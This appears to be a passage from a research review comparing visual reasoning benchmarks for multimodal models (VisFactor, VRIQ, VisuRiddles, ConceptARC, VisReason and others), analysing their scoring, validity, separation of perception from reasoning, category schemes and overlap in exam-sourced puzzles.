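Of VisFactor's factors, only induction clearly measures abstract visual reasoning, and it has a single test with 28 items. The others are skills that abstract puzzles may draw on, such as finding a hidden figure or tracking a rotation. VisFactor's overall score is therefore a broad measure of visual skills.

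Huang and colleagues score VisFactor more strictly than the original human tests. In the original paper-folding test, the solver picks one of five sheets. In VisFactor, the model judges each sheet separately and gets credit only if all five yes-or-no answers are right. This lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$. Similar changes to other tests bring the chance level for the whole benchmark down to 2.9%.

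Scores under this system can be lower than a model's accuracy on individual answers. In the card-rotation test, GPT-5.5 got 88% of single judgments right but only 50% of the sets of eight. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about $0.88^8 \approx 36\%$ of the sets. Instead, its errors were concentrated in certain sets, as we would expect if it handled some shapes reliably but not others.

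Paper folding appears in both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31% on it in Mind's Eye, within the range expected from guessing, but 35% in VisFactor, where guessing would give 3%. VisFactor's version has only 20 items, and models may have seen the decades-old originals in training. Still, the result is a reason to think Gemini 2.5 Pro had some ability at the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 80%, above the students' 63%.

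Huang and colleagues also wrote programs that generate new items for 12 of the tests, with controls such as the number of folds or the size of a grid. GPT-4.1 scored 28.9% on easy items, 23.2% on normal ones and 22.0% on hard ones, while GPT-5.5 scored 73.6%, 60.4% and 50.4%. They say GPT-4.1's scores were nearly flat because the model was too weak to show the difference. The same explanation could apply to the flat scores in Mind's Eye, where a stronger model might show a decline.

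### Whether human factors carry over to models

On their project page, *VisFactor Leaderboard* (2025), Huang and colleagues state that each converted test preserves its intended cognitive factor. This is plausible for only some of the tests. Perceptual speed and closure speed partly concern how fast a person works, but VisFactor scores only accuracy. In the memory tests, the pictures to remember stay in the model's input, so the model can look back at them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the original names for consistency with the kit.

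Their own experiment with associative memory shows how much the conversion can matter. With 80 pairs of pictures and numbers, GPT-4.1 recalled 93% of the numbers when the pictures showed familiar objects, but 33% when they were abstract line patterns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 86% to 10%. The models apparently relied on having a name for each picture. People might also do worse with abstract patterns, but the study has no human scores for this comparison.

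Even a perfect conversion would not guarantee the same factors in models. Two tests belong to one factor because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, perhaps because the tests share mental processes or because people learn both skills through similar schooling. Models learn differently, so their scores may correlate differently. Checking this requires comparing test scores across many models.

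Sinha and colleagues did not analyze this pattern. They suggest using the q-matrix in statistical models that estimate each solver's skills, but report no such analysis. Most scores were near chance, so they would have provided little information for estimating those skills.

Huang and colleagues went further, though they report no factor analysis. They found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which means that models that did well on some tests generally did well on the others. This supports the reliability of the total score, but it isn't evidence for ten separate abilities. For $k$ tests with an average correlation of $\bar r$, the standardized version of alpha is

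$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

With 20 tests and an average correlation of about 0.5, as in VisFactor, this gives 0.95. A single general ability could produce that result.

Their better evidence is that tests of the same factor correlated more strongly (0.70 on average) than tests of different factors (0.49). After they subtracted each model's average to remove its general level, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.06. Some of the human grouping therefore seems to hold in models, though not much. The comparison uses only 14 pairs of tests. Induction and logical reasoning, the two factors closest to puzzle solving, have one test each, so the comparison provides no support for them.

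Tests of the same factor also tend to look alike. In all three closure-speed tests, for example, the solver has to name something with parts missing, so the shared format could explain why their scores correlate. The two spatial-scanning tests leave little variation to correlate, because no model scored above 16% on one of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on that test and 87.5% on the other.

VisFactor's correlations with other benchmarks don't establish its validity. Its total score correlates at 0.93 with VisualPuzzles but only 0.23 with VisualSphinx, another set of abstract puzzles. Huang and colleagues interpret the high correlation as a sign of validity and the low one as a sign that VisFactor adds something new. By that reasoning, almost any result would count in the benchmark's favor. Some of the correlations are also based on very few models.

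Researchers have tested more directly whether human ability factors appear in language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who expected to find factors such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, taken from a later theory that builds on Carroll's. Instead, they found one general factor behind every benchmark and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

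*CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 language models with people on psychological tasks. On the 12 main measures, one dimension was enough to describe the models' scores, and sorting the tasks into their five intended groups gave no reliable improvement. A fuller set of measures gave two dimensions, the larger of which was closely related to model size. Correlations between tasks also differed somewhat between models and people. Two working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models, while another pair correlated at 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models.

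These studies of language models don't rule out separate visual abilities, because they mostly used text. When the sample ranges from very weak to very strong models, general differences in size and training may also hide narrower abilities. A better test for Mind's Eye or VisFactor would apply Campbell and Fiske's check to many models of similar overall strength.

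## VRIQ and related studies: separating what a model sees from how it reasons

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built VRIQ to separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in finding the rule. The benchmark has 1,391 four-option items in five categories: 3D visualization, figure rotation, matrix prediction, odd-one-out and sequence completion. Each category includes abstract items, which use shapes (788 in total), and natural items, which use pictures of real things (603 in total). The abstract and natural items follow the same category definitions but are different puzzles.

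The team adapted some of the abstract items from aptitude and civil service tests and wrote the rest and all the natural items. They kept an item only if two people solved it separately and agreed on the answer. This filter may partly explain why people got 90% of the abstract items right, compared with about 51% on MM-IQ and VisuLogic. It also makes flawed items a less likely explanation for low model scores.

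### Three recent models, three profiles

Each cell in the table gives the score on abstract pictures, then the score on natural ones. Every human score comes from 60 answers, and the 20 participants had no time limit.

| Category | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualization | 85.0% / 96.7% | 44.8% / 55.0% | 23.8% / 50.5% | 35.2% / 55.0% |
| Figure rotation | 93.3% / 98.3% | 84.8% / 35.1% | 76.8% / 74.2% | 55.1% / 80.4% |
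| Matrix prediction | 88.3% / 96.7% | 80.1% / 80.1% | 46.1% / 86.3% | 60.3% / 89.7% |
| Odd-one-out | 91.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 79.9% | 60.4% / 89.9% | 30.2% / 96.0% |
| Sequence completion | 93.3% / 98.3% | 79.7% / 85.0% | 27.8% / 82.0% | 25.6% / 70.0% |
| Unweighted mean | 90.3% / 97.7% | 70.9% / 67.0% | 47.0% / 76.6% | 41.3% / 78.2% |

On abstract pictures, Sol leads in every category. Opus scores twice as high as Gemini on odd-one-out items but 14 points lower on matrices. Both are near chance on sequences, where Sol solves 80%.

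The models rank differently on natural pictures. Sol comes last on rotation, matrices and odd-one-out, and its rotation score is 50 points lower than with abstract shapes. People and Gemini did better on the natural rotation items than on the abstract ones, so the natural items aren't harder in general. "Figure rotation" therefore seems to cover at least two different tasks for Sol, and a single score for the category would hide the difference.

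Some of the differences between models may come from the test conditions. Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the other two could write 1,024. If this limit included hidden reasoning, as such limits often do, those two models may have run out of tokens before answering, especially on the harder abstract items. The team also shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels, the area of a 500-by-500 square, which may have blurred small details.

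Sol's profile also varied with reasoning effort. At medium effort, it scored 15 points lower on abstract sequences than at high effort, but 5 points higher on abstract 3D items. Each setting had only one run, so some of this difference may be chance.

### What image tools changed

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested image tools with only one model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025. The tools let it crop, zoom and rotate a picture and run programs it wrote.

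| Category | Abstract, without and with tools | Gain | Natural, without and with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure rotation | 41.9%, 68.2% | +26.3 | 40.2%, 91.8% | +51.6 |
| 3D visualization | 23.8%, 35.2% | +11.4 | 48.6%, 96.4% | +47.8 |
| Odd-one-out | 31.1%, 52.8% | +21.7 | 59.1%, 69.8% | +10.7 |
| Matrix prediction | 35.5%, 46.8% | +11.3 | 62.3%, 75.3% | +13.0 |
| Sequence completion | 36.8%, 48.9% | +12.1 | 69.0%, 80.0% | +11.0 |

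Performance improved most on rotation puzzles in both sets. In one item, a compass turns from panel to panel. o3 rotated the picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compared the results with the options, so it didn't have to predict how the picture would look after each turn.

On 3D items, the gain depended heavily on the kind of picture. o3 became nearly perfect on items with natural pictures but still missed almost two thirds of the abstract ones. The small gain on abstract solids resembles the VisuLogic result, where Vis2State's tools hardly helped with spatial items.

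o3 also got extra computation and the ability to run code, so the gains don't measure perception alone. Even with the tools, it miscounted the circles in one abstract matrix after spending almost six minutes on it, cropping 13 regions and trying to detect the circles eight times. It also missed the rule that circles that are black in both of the first two panels disappear from the third, so it might still have answered incorrectly if it had seen the circles correctly.

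### The describe-then-solve test

MARVEL's perception questions cover only panel counts and one detail. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues instead have the model describe the whole puzzle, as if to someone who can't see it, then reason and answer in the same response. GPT-5.2 compares the description with a human-checked reference and fails it if important objects, panels or options are wrong or missing. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions.

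The test uses a subset called DiagVRIQ, which contains 209 natural items: 98 matrices, 51 odd-one-out puzzles and 60 sequences. The team left out 3D and rotation items because a description would either lose too much of the picture or give away the transformation. The test therefore can't diagnose errors in the spatial categories, where the models' scores on natural pictures were often lowest.

Let $d$ be the share of correct descriptions, $a_1$ the model's accuracy after a correct description and $a_0$ its accuracy after a failed one. Its overall accuracy is

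$$a = d\,a_1 + (1-d)\,a_0.$$

The published counts give these values:

| Model | Correct descriptions | Right after a correct description | Right after a failed description | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 25 of 209 | 52.0% (13 of 25) | 23.4% (43 of 184) | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130 of 209 | 69.2% (90 of 130) | 22.8% (18 of 79) | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 193 of 209 | 90.7% (175 of 193) | 12.5% (2 of 16) | 84.7% |
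| Claude Opus 5 | 179 of 209 | 91.1% (163 of 179) | 90.0% (27 of 30) | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 177 of 209 | 88.1% (156 of 177) | 87.5% (28 of 32) | 88.0% |

For Qwen, the formula gives

$$0.622 \times 69.2\% + 0.378 \times 22.8\% \approx 51.7\%.$$

When Qwen described a puzzle incorrectly, it did no better than guessing. It solved 69.2% of the puzzles it described correctly, so its overall score would rise to that level if it described every puzzle correctly and solved them at the same rate.

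A second experiment, in which the team gave three of the models the reference descriptions along with the pictures, allows a check on this prediction. Qwen then solved about 66% of the items, LLaVA 48% and GPT-4o 88%, close to the 69%, 52% and 91% that the formula predicts. For these older models, the split is a fairly good guide to how much a correct description would help. Even with correct descriptions, Qwen failed about a third of the puzzles, so it had trouble with the reasoning too.

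Checking a model's description of a puzzle doesn't separate perception from reasoning in the newest models. Sol was right about 88% of the time whether its description passed or failed, and Opus about 90%, so a failed description doesn't mean the model missed what mattered. A model may leave a detail out of its description and still use it. It may also solve the puzzle in hidden reasoning before writing the description.

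The judge's errors can't fully explain this. The judge and people disagreed on about 17 of Sol's 209 descriptions. Even if the judge had wrongly marked all 17 as bad, and Sol had solved all of those puzzles, Sol would still have solved 11 of the 15 puzzles whose descriptions really were bad.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that the strongest models still get 9% to 12% of items wrong after a correct description. They correctly infer that an accurate description isn't enough for reliable performance. But for Sol and Opus, the error rate is the same after a failed description, so it doesn't measure how often their reasoning fails. Some of the errors after a correct description may come from details that the models misread but the judge didn't require.

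Writing a description may also change how well a model does. GPT-4o solved 91 of VRIQ's 146 natural matrices in the main test and 86 of the 98 in DiagVRIQ. If it had solved the same 86 in the main test, it would have solved only 5 of the other 48, far fewer than guessing would get. Asking it to describe the picture first probably helped, although each test was a single run with a different prompt.

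### Describing each picture on its own

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps more strictly. A model first describes each picture without seeing the others, so the descriptions can't compare pictures or hint at the rule. It then solves the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

The study used three sets of puzzles: Mini-ARC, which has small colored grids; Bongard-LOGO; and ACRE, in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up. With descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. The score of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

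They also had GPT-4o describe the ACRE pictures for LLaVA-1.5. This raised LLaVA's score to 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o reached by itself. LLaVA could evidently do most of the reasoning in ACRE once it had good descriptions, which is strong evidence of a perception problem on that task. But we can't infer much from ACRE about puzzles with harder rules.

Wang and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. When the models had only the pictures, perception accounted for 103 of 120 failures. With descriptions, perception errors fell to 62, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. Evidently, the models couldn't solve some of the puzzles they had misread even when they read them correctly.

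The counting rule explains why these reasoning errors didn't show up before. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a model that would fail at both steps gets a perception error. Let $p$ be the chance that a model reads a puzzle correctly and $r$ the chance that it then reasons correctly. The share of failures that this method attributes to perception is

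$$\frac{1-p}{1-pr}.$$

If $p$ and $r$ are both 50%, the model fails 75% of puzzles, and two thirds of those failures count as perception errors even though it is equally bad at both steps. So if 80% of failures count as perception errors, that doesn't mean perfect perception would fix 80% of them.

### VisuRiddles and the content of a description

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisuRiddles*, went further and replaced the pictures with text. Their benchmark has 1,000 items. Most are in categories that closely match VisuLogic's, and the rest are 100 Sudoku and 100 RAVEN puzzles. People scored between 59% and 68% on the six categories for which the paper gives human results. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, averaged 34.9% across all eight categories.

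The text experiment used a program that draws new puzzles and writes an exact description of each. GPT-4o's seven category scores average 27.6% with pictures and 57.6% with descriptions, though the paper gives the second average as 60.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 30.9% with pictures to 73.6% with descriptions.

Scores on the spatial items suggest that the descriptions included some of the reasoning. GPT-4o rose from 32% to 100% on these items and Qwen from 40% to 100%, though neither came close to 100% in any other category. If a description states which faces of a box touch, for example, the solver no longer has to fold the box mentally, which may be the whole difficulty of the puzzle.

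As with MARVEL's panel descriptions, even plain wording can single out the feature the rule depends on. For example, "three triangles" gives the solver the relevant information if the rule is about number, but omits it if the rule is about angle.

Studies have tried to limit this problem. Wang and colleagues describe each picture separately, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had people remove any mention of the rule. *Seeing with You* (2026) trains a model to write descriptions for a solver. That model sometimes wrote down the final answer, so a separate language model checks for leaks. Even with these precautions, a neutral-looking description can still pick out the right features.

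Wang and colleagues argue that any gain in their experiment must come from better perception, because separate descriptions don't make the rule easier to find. But the extra text may also help by organizing the facts, as writing down the puzzle's state apparently helped DeepSeek in Jin and colleagues' VisuLogic test. Models may also be better at reasoning about words than about images, even when they see the images correctly.

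A defender of the perception account could reply that choosing the right features is part of seeing, which is reasonable when the features are objects. People notice three triangles without deliberate reasoning, and Wang and colleagues define perception as recognizing meaningful objects. The reply is weaker for features that matter only under a particular rule. Yan and colleagues mention models that can't tell whether to look at a figure's axis of symmetry or its right angles. A solver often has to guess at a rule before it knows which of these to look for, so there may be no clear boundary between perception and reasoning.

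The training results in VisuRiddles also suggest that perception and reasoning both matter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 24.6%. Training on descriptions alone raised its score to 33.3%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 29.4%. Adding worked reasoning to the descriptions gave 39.5%, and reinforcement learning on top of that gave 46.8%. Descriptions alone helped more than reinforcement learning alone, but more than half of the total gain came after the team added training in reasoning. Yan and colleagues call perception the primary bottleneck, a stronger claim than these results support.

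### How much of the failure is visual?

Newer models also make many visual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. They classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

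More time to reason helped little with visual questions. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four related questions correctly on four attempts each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

However, the 73% isn't an estimate for abstract puzzles, because only 16 of the questions involve finding a pattern and applying it. More than a third directly test skills such as counting objects or reading text in a picture. The total also mostly reflects weaker models. The two lowest-scoring models account for almost a third of all failures, while the best model answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the causes of the failures. A second model agreed with it 84% of the time, but people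 only spot-checked the labels.

The share also depends on what counts as reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to reasoning. Latent inference means working out something the picture doesn't show, such as an earlier event or a hidden quantity. Many people would call that reasoning, which would raise the reasoning share to 46%.

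A fairer comparison replaces each ability in turn with a perfect substitute. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) does this on a task in which a model learns a visual concept from one example that fits it and a few that don't. In one condition, the model reasons from the true attributes of every picture. In the other, the model identifies the attributes itself, and a program reasons perfectly from them. The substitution that raises the score more suggests which ability is weaker.

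Reasoning was the larger weakness for the Qwen3-VL models and most of the Gemma 4 models. Perception was the larger weakness for most InternVL3.5 models and for the strongest Gemma model, which scored 0.85 with correct attributes and 0.79 with perfect reasoning. These results are evidence against a general perception bottleneck, though giving a model the true attributes may also help its reasoning by indicating which properties to consider.

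### Right answers from unintended rules

Accuracy can also overstate a model's ability, because right answers may come from shortcuts like the one in RAVEN's answer options. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives a simpler visual example, in which a model answers correctly but points to the wrong part of the picture as evidence.

Testing the same idea in several different puzzles can catch shortcuts, because a trick that works on one puzzle would probably fail on the others. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) does this with colored grid puzzles in the style of ARC. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. For sameness, one task involves keeping only objects with the same shape, another involves keeping only lines that run in the same direction, and a third involves comparing the two halves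 of a grid.

With up to three attempts, people solved 83% to 97% of the test grids for each concept. GPT-4, which got the grids as text, solved 3% to 33%. Models have improved a great deal since then. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems had passed 90% on the first version of ARC by February 2026.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules behind such scores. They gave three models all 480 ConceptARC test grids and asked for the output grid and the rule in words. They then classified each rule as intended if it used the idea the puzzle was about, unintended if it fit the examples in some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit them.

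In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the grid as numbers, generated a rule that removes the two smallest objects and breaks ties by the number representing each color. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong output for the test grid.

The table shows results with programming tools. Its third column gives the share of correct text-version answers that came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

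| Model | Text: right grids | Of these, other rules | Pictures: right grids | Pictures: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People saw the grids as pictures and got 73% right on their first attempt. About 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. With text, o3 therefore matched people's accuracy but used the intended ideas less often. With pictures, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size. Scoring only the finished grids would therefore miss much of their correct reasoning.

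The percentages make the comparison with people look more certain than it is. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers, and they had no rules for the wrong answers. People also never saw the number codes that led the models to use shortcuts. The team acknowledges that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

A stated rule may not reveal how a model reached its answer either. The grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined. But when they ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule's classification stayed the same across all three runs only about 55% of the time. The results are better evidence of a model's general tendency than of its method on any one puzzle.

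A few examples often fit several rules, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily wrong. It matters only if it fails on new grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used a generator to make 100 new tasks for each concept, with ten test grids per task. The models received the grids as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. A benchmark with one test grid per task would therefore count many tasks as solved that the model can't solve consistently. The study doesn't establish whether the model had the wrong rule in these cases or misapplied the right one.

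Mondorf and colleagues also checked whether the concepts were recognizable, which few of the puzzle benchmarks above have done for their categories. A person who didn't know the labels chose the intended concept for 96.75% of the tasks. Qwen's scores ranged from 83% on "center" to 33% on "count".

The concepts matched the model's internal processing less well. Mondorf and colleagues measured how often Qwen represented two tasks with the same label as more similar than two tasks with different labels, where 50% would mean no relationship. At the layer with the clearest pattern, the rate was 73% for tasks that shared an action, such as recoloring or moving an object, and 64.5% for tasks that shared a concept. Qwen seems to group the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the benchmark is meant to test. However, nobody has shown that it uses this grouping to solve them.

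## How the schemes compare: overlap, coverage, balance and validity

*PuzzleVQA* (2024) has 2,000 computer-generated pattern puzzles, grouped by whether they involve numbers, colors, shapes, sizes or a pair of these. VisReason, the benchmark in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, has 1,505 questions in ten categories that range from Sudoku to identifying where a photograph was taken.

### Three items under eleven schemes

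Suppose someone has to sort these three items:

- Moving square: a black square moves clockwise around the edge of a 3-by-3 grid, one cell per panel, and the solver picks the next panel.
- Folded sheet: pictures show a sheet of paper folded twice with a hole punched through it, and the solver picks the unfolded sheet.
- Line crossings: the lines in three panels cross at one, two and three points, so the next panel needs four crossings.

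The labels below follow the published definitions, though each benchmark's own annotators might decide some cases differently.

| Scheme | Moving square | Folded sheet | Line crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's matrix rules | Progression | None | Progression |
| Małkiński and Mańdziuk's dimensions | Completion, explicit rule | None (no hidden rule) | Completion, explicit rule |
| MARVEL | Temporal movement | 3D geometry (nearest) | Mathematical |
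| MM-IQ | Temporal movement | 3D geometry | Mathematics |
| VisuLogic | Position | Spatial | Quantity |
| VisualPuzzles | Inductive | Spatial | Inductive |
| Mind's Eye | Relation | Transformation | Abstraction |
| VisFactor | Induction | Visualization | Induction |
| VRIQ | Sequence completion | 3D visualization | Sequence completion |
| VisReason | Inductive | 3D-spatial | Inductive |
| PuzzleVQA | None | None | Numbers |

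Eight of the eleven schemes have a category for the folded sheet, and none of the eight puts the moving square or the line crossings in it. MARVEL, MM-IQ, VisuLogic and Mind's Eye put those two items in separate categories, while six other schemes give them the same label. VisuLogic's category scores will therefore show if a model counts well but tracks positions poorly, whereas VRIQ includes both items in its sequence score.

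Category names don't reliably show which scores are comparable. In MARVEL and MM-IQ, "spatial relationship" means a fixed arrangement, such as two shapes that touch, so the folded-sheet puzzle belongs in a different category, while in VisuLogic it belongs under "spatial". VisuLogic's "position" is close to MM-IQ's "temporal movement", despite the different names.

An item's category also depends on how its question is worded. If the third item showed one tangle of lines and asked for the number of crossings, there would be no rule to find. VisualPuzzles would then probably class it as algorithmic, and VisReason would class it as pattern counting. The moving square could also fit two categories in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, one for black and white blocks and another for position, style, attribute and count. The line crossings would also fit the second category.

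### What the categories cover

Eight schemes have a category for folding and other work with solids. MARVEL, MM-IQ, VisuLogic, PuzzleVQA and VisReason have one for counting or calculation. Only MM-IQ has categories for visual instructions and concrete objects, and only VisFactor has one for memory. ReasonBench, a set of 1,613 items in *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (2025), has groups defined by content, such as symmetry, but also a group defined by source, the 35 Mensa puzzles.

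Few schemes start from an established theory. *StemBind* (2026) names VisFactor, M3GIA and SpatialViz-Bench as benchmarks that organize visual reasoning by a taxonomy of human abilities or spatial visualization. Mind's Eye and MARVEL also refer to psychological research but interpret it more freely.

VisReason has the widest range. The item counts below come from the published percentages, and they add up to exactly 1,505.

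| Group | Category | Items | People | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Localized reasoning | 80 | 81.7% | 44.2% |
| Perceptual | Spot the difference | 60 | 77.4% | 4.8% |
| Perceptual | Pattern counting | 46 | 66.9% | 50.0% |
| Structural | 3D-spatial reasoning | 130 | 71.6% | 43.9% |
| Structural | Board games | 135 | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Structural | Sudoku | 200 | 45.6% | 30.0% |
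| Conceptual | Geolocation | 200 | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Conceptual | Cue insight | 111 | 74.8% | 68.5% |
| Conceptual | Inductive reasoning | 275 | 80.6% | 53.1% |
| Conceptual | Deductive reasoning | 268 | 78.1% | 53.7% |

Only the inductive category, 18% of the items, clearly requires the solver to find a hidden rule. The other categories add breadth, but some measure something quite different. VisReason excludes questions that depend on outside knowledge, yet working out where a photograph was taken is hardly possible without knowing what different places look like. Gemini 3 Pro also came closest to human performance on these photograph questions.

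The answer format partly explains the very low score for spotting differences. In that category and in localized reasoning, the solver has to draw a box around the target. A box counts only if the area it shares with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two cover. If the correct box is 10 by 10 pixels and the model draws a 15-by-15 box around it, the ratio is 100/225, or 44%, so the model gets no credit even though it found the right spot.

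Even VisReason uses only still images, as the paper acknowledges. None of the eleven schemes has a category for change over real time, such as a square that speeds up during a video, or for causation, such as working out which of three switches lights a lamp. ACRE, one of the puzzle sets that Wang and colleagues used, tests something like causation, but it belongs to none of these schemes. The schemes also lack a category for interaction, in which the solver could try a move, see the result and revise the rule. These gaps matter much more for a benchmark that claims to measure abstract reasoning in general than for one that claims only to measure performance on exam-style puzzles.

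Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that visual puzzles cover only part of reasoning. They cite the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which divides fluid reasoning into deductive reasoning (mostly tested with words), quantitative reasoning, and inductive reasoning (often tested with figures). In their view, Raven's matrices and ARC measure only inductive reasoning. They also say that visual tests mostly involve perceptual abstraction, such as seeing that two shapes are both triangles, rather than conceptual abstraction, such as recognizing that a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments.

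This is a good objection to treating a matrix score as a measure of general reasoning. It applies less well to VisualPuzzles, which has a deductive category, or to the many counting items in MM-IQ. MM-IQ also has an item with a candle, a flashlight and a street lamp that closely resembles the measuring instruments example, so pictures can test conceptual abstraction. But such items need outside knowledge, so a benchmark that avoids outside knowledge will probably test little conceptual abstraction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own benchmark is narrow in a different way, since it consists of formal proofs and so measures deduction rather than induction.

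### How much each category counts

The benchmarks differ greatly in how evenly they fill their categories.

| Benchmark | Largest category | Smallest category | Ratio | Overall score weights equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IQ | Mathematics, about 935 | Concrete object, 38 | 25 | Items |
| MARVEL | Mathematical, 240 | 3D geometry, 20 | 12 | Items |
| VisReason | Inductive, 275 | Pattern counting, 46 | 6 | Categories |
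| VisuLogic | Quantity, 353 | Attribute, 82 | 4.3 | Items |
| VRIQ (abstract) | 3D visualization, 210 | Odd-one-out, 106 | 2 | Categories |
| Mind's Eye | Relation and transformation, 300 each | Abstraction, 200 | 1.5 | Items |
| VisualPuzzles | Spatial, 286 | Deductive, 200 | 1.4 | Items |
| PuzzleVQA | All ten have 200 | | 1 | Both |

VisFactor's overall scores match an average that weights its 20 tests equally. Closure speed, which has three tests, therefore counts three times as much as induction, which has one.

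Gemini 3 Pro's average on VisReason would rise from the published 47.5% to about 51% if every item counted equally, mainly because the spot-the-difference category would lose most of its weight. The choice of weighting also changes the order of a few models with similar scores, as it did on MM-IQ.

A model can score higher on one benchmark than on another just because the mix of puzzles differs. Counting and calculation make up about 53% of MARVEL, if its quantity and mathematical patterns are combined, and about 35% of both MM-IQ and VisuLogic. A model that solves 80% of these items and 40% of everything else would score 61% on MARVEL and 54% on VisuLogic. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that VisuLogic has harder puzzles.

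### Puzzles from the same exam

At least seven benchmarks take puzzles from the Chinese civil service exam or its preparation materials: MARVEL, MM-IQ, VisualPuzzles, VisReason, PRISM-Bench, Human-Aligned Bench and ReasonBench. The exam was a major source of logical reasoning questions for VisualPuzzles, while PRISM-Bench took all its raw puzzles from exam materials. VisuLogic's categories suggest that it draws on the exam too, and VRIQ includes some civil service items. Mind's Eye, PuzzleVQA and the large matrix collections don't depend on the exam because programs generate their items, and VisFactor adapts a test kit from 1976.

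Results from the exam-based benchmarks therefore aren't fully independent. A model that does badly on folding puzzles in both MM-IQ and VisualPuzzles may be bad at folding, or it may have trouble with the way this exam draws boxes. Testing it on a generated set in another drawing style would help distinguish these explanations much more than a third exam-based benchmark would. The similar share of counting items in MM-IQ and VisuLogic may also come from the exam and its preparation materials, rather than from any theory about how important counting is.

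Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the 445 benchmarks in their review took items from human exams or other existing sources. They warn that exam writers choose questions to suit people. In a mathematics exam without calculators, for example, the numbers are easy to work with, so the results may not predict how a model handles larger ones. The figure puzzles have a similar limitation. Candidates have about a minute for each, so the exam is unlikely to include rules that take twenty minutes to find, even though a model could spend that long.

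Models may also have seen many of the puzzles in training. The exam materials are plentiful and public, often with answers and explanations. Qian and colleagues started with more than 16,000 raw puzzles and kept 1,027. Translating the question or redrawing the figure makes a copy harder to detect. In 2024 and 2025, most models scored near chance on MM-IQ and VisuLogic, so exposure can't have helped them much. A benefit from exposure is harder to rule out for newer models, which score higher and have more recent training data.

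Training sets built from such puzzles pose a more specific risk. MM-IQ released one, and Zhu and colleagues made another from exam puzzles. Removing one benchmark's test items from such a set doesn't remove those of the other six. VisReason plans to add 3D items from each year's new exam, which would reduce exposure as long as the exam is newer than the model, but would not make the benchmark more independent of the others.

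### Comparing one model's scores on two benchmarks

If two benchmarks both measure the ability to find patterns, their results should agree. In tests by Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without tools scored 85.2% on PuzzleVQA but only 38.8% on the inductive items of VisualPuzzles. GLM-5.3-Flash had a larger gap, scoring 89.4% and 35.4%.

A typical PuzzleVQA item, reproduced by Sule and colleagues, shows a hexagon with six colored parts. The red parts contain 6 and 5, the green parts 5 and 6, and the orange parts 9 and a question mark. The two numbers in each color add up to 11, so the missing number is 2.

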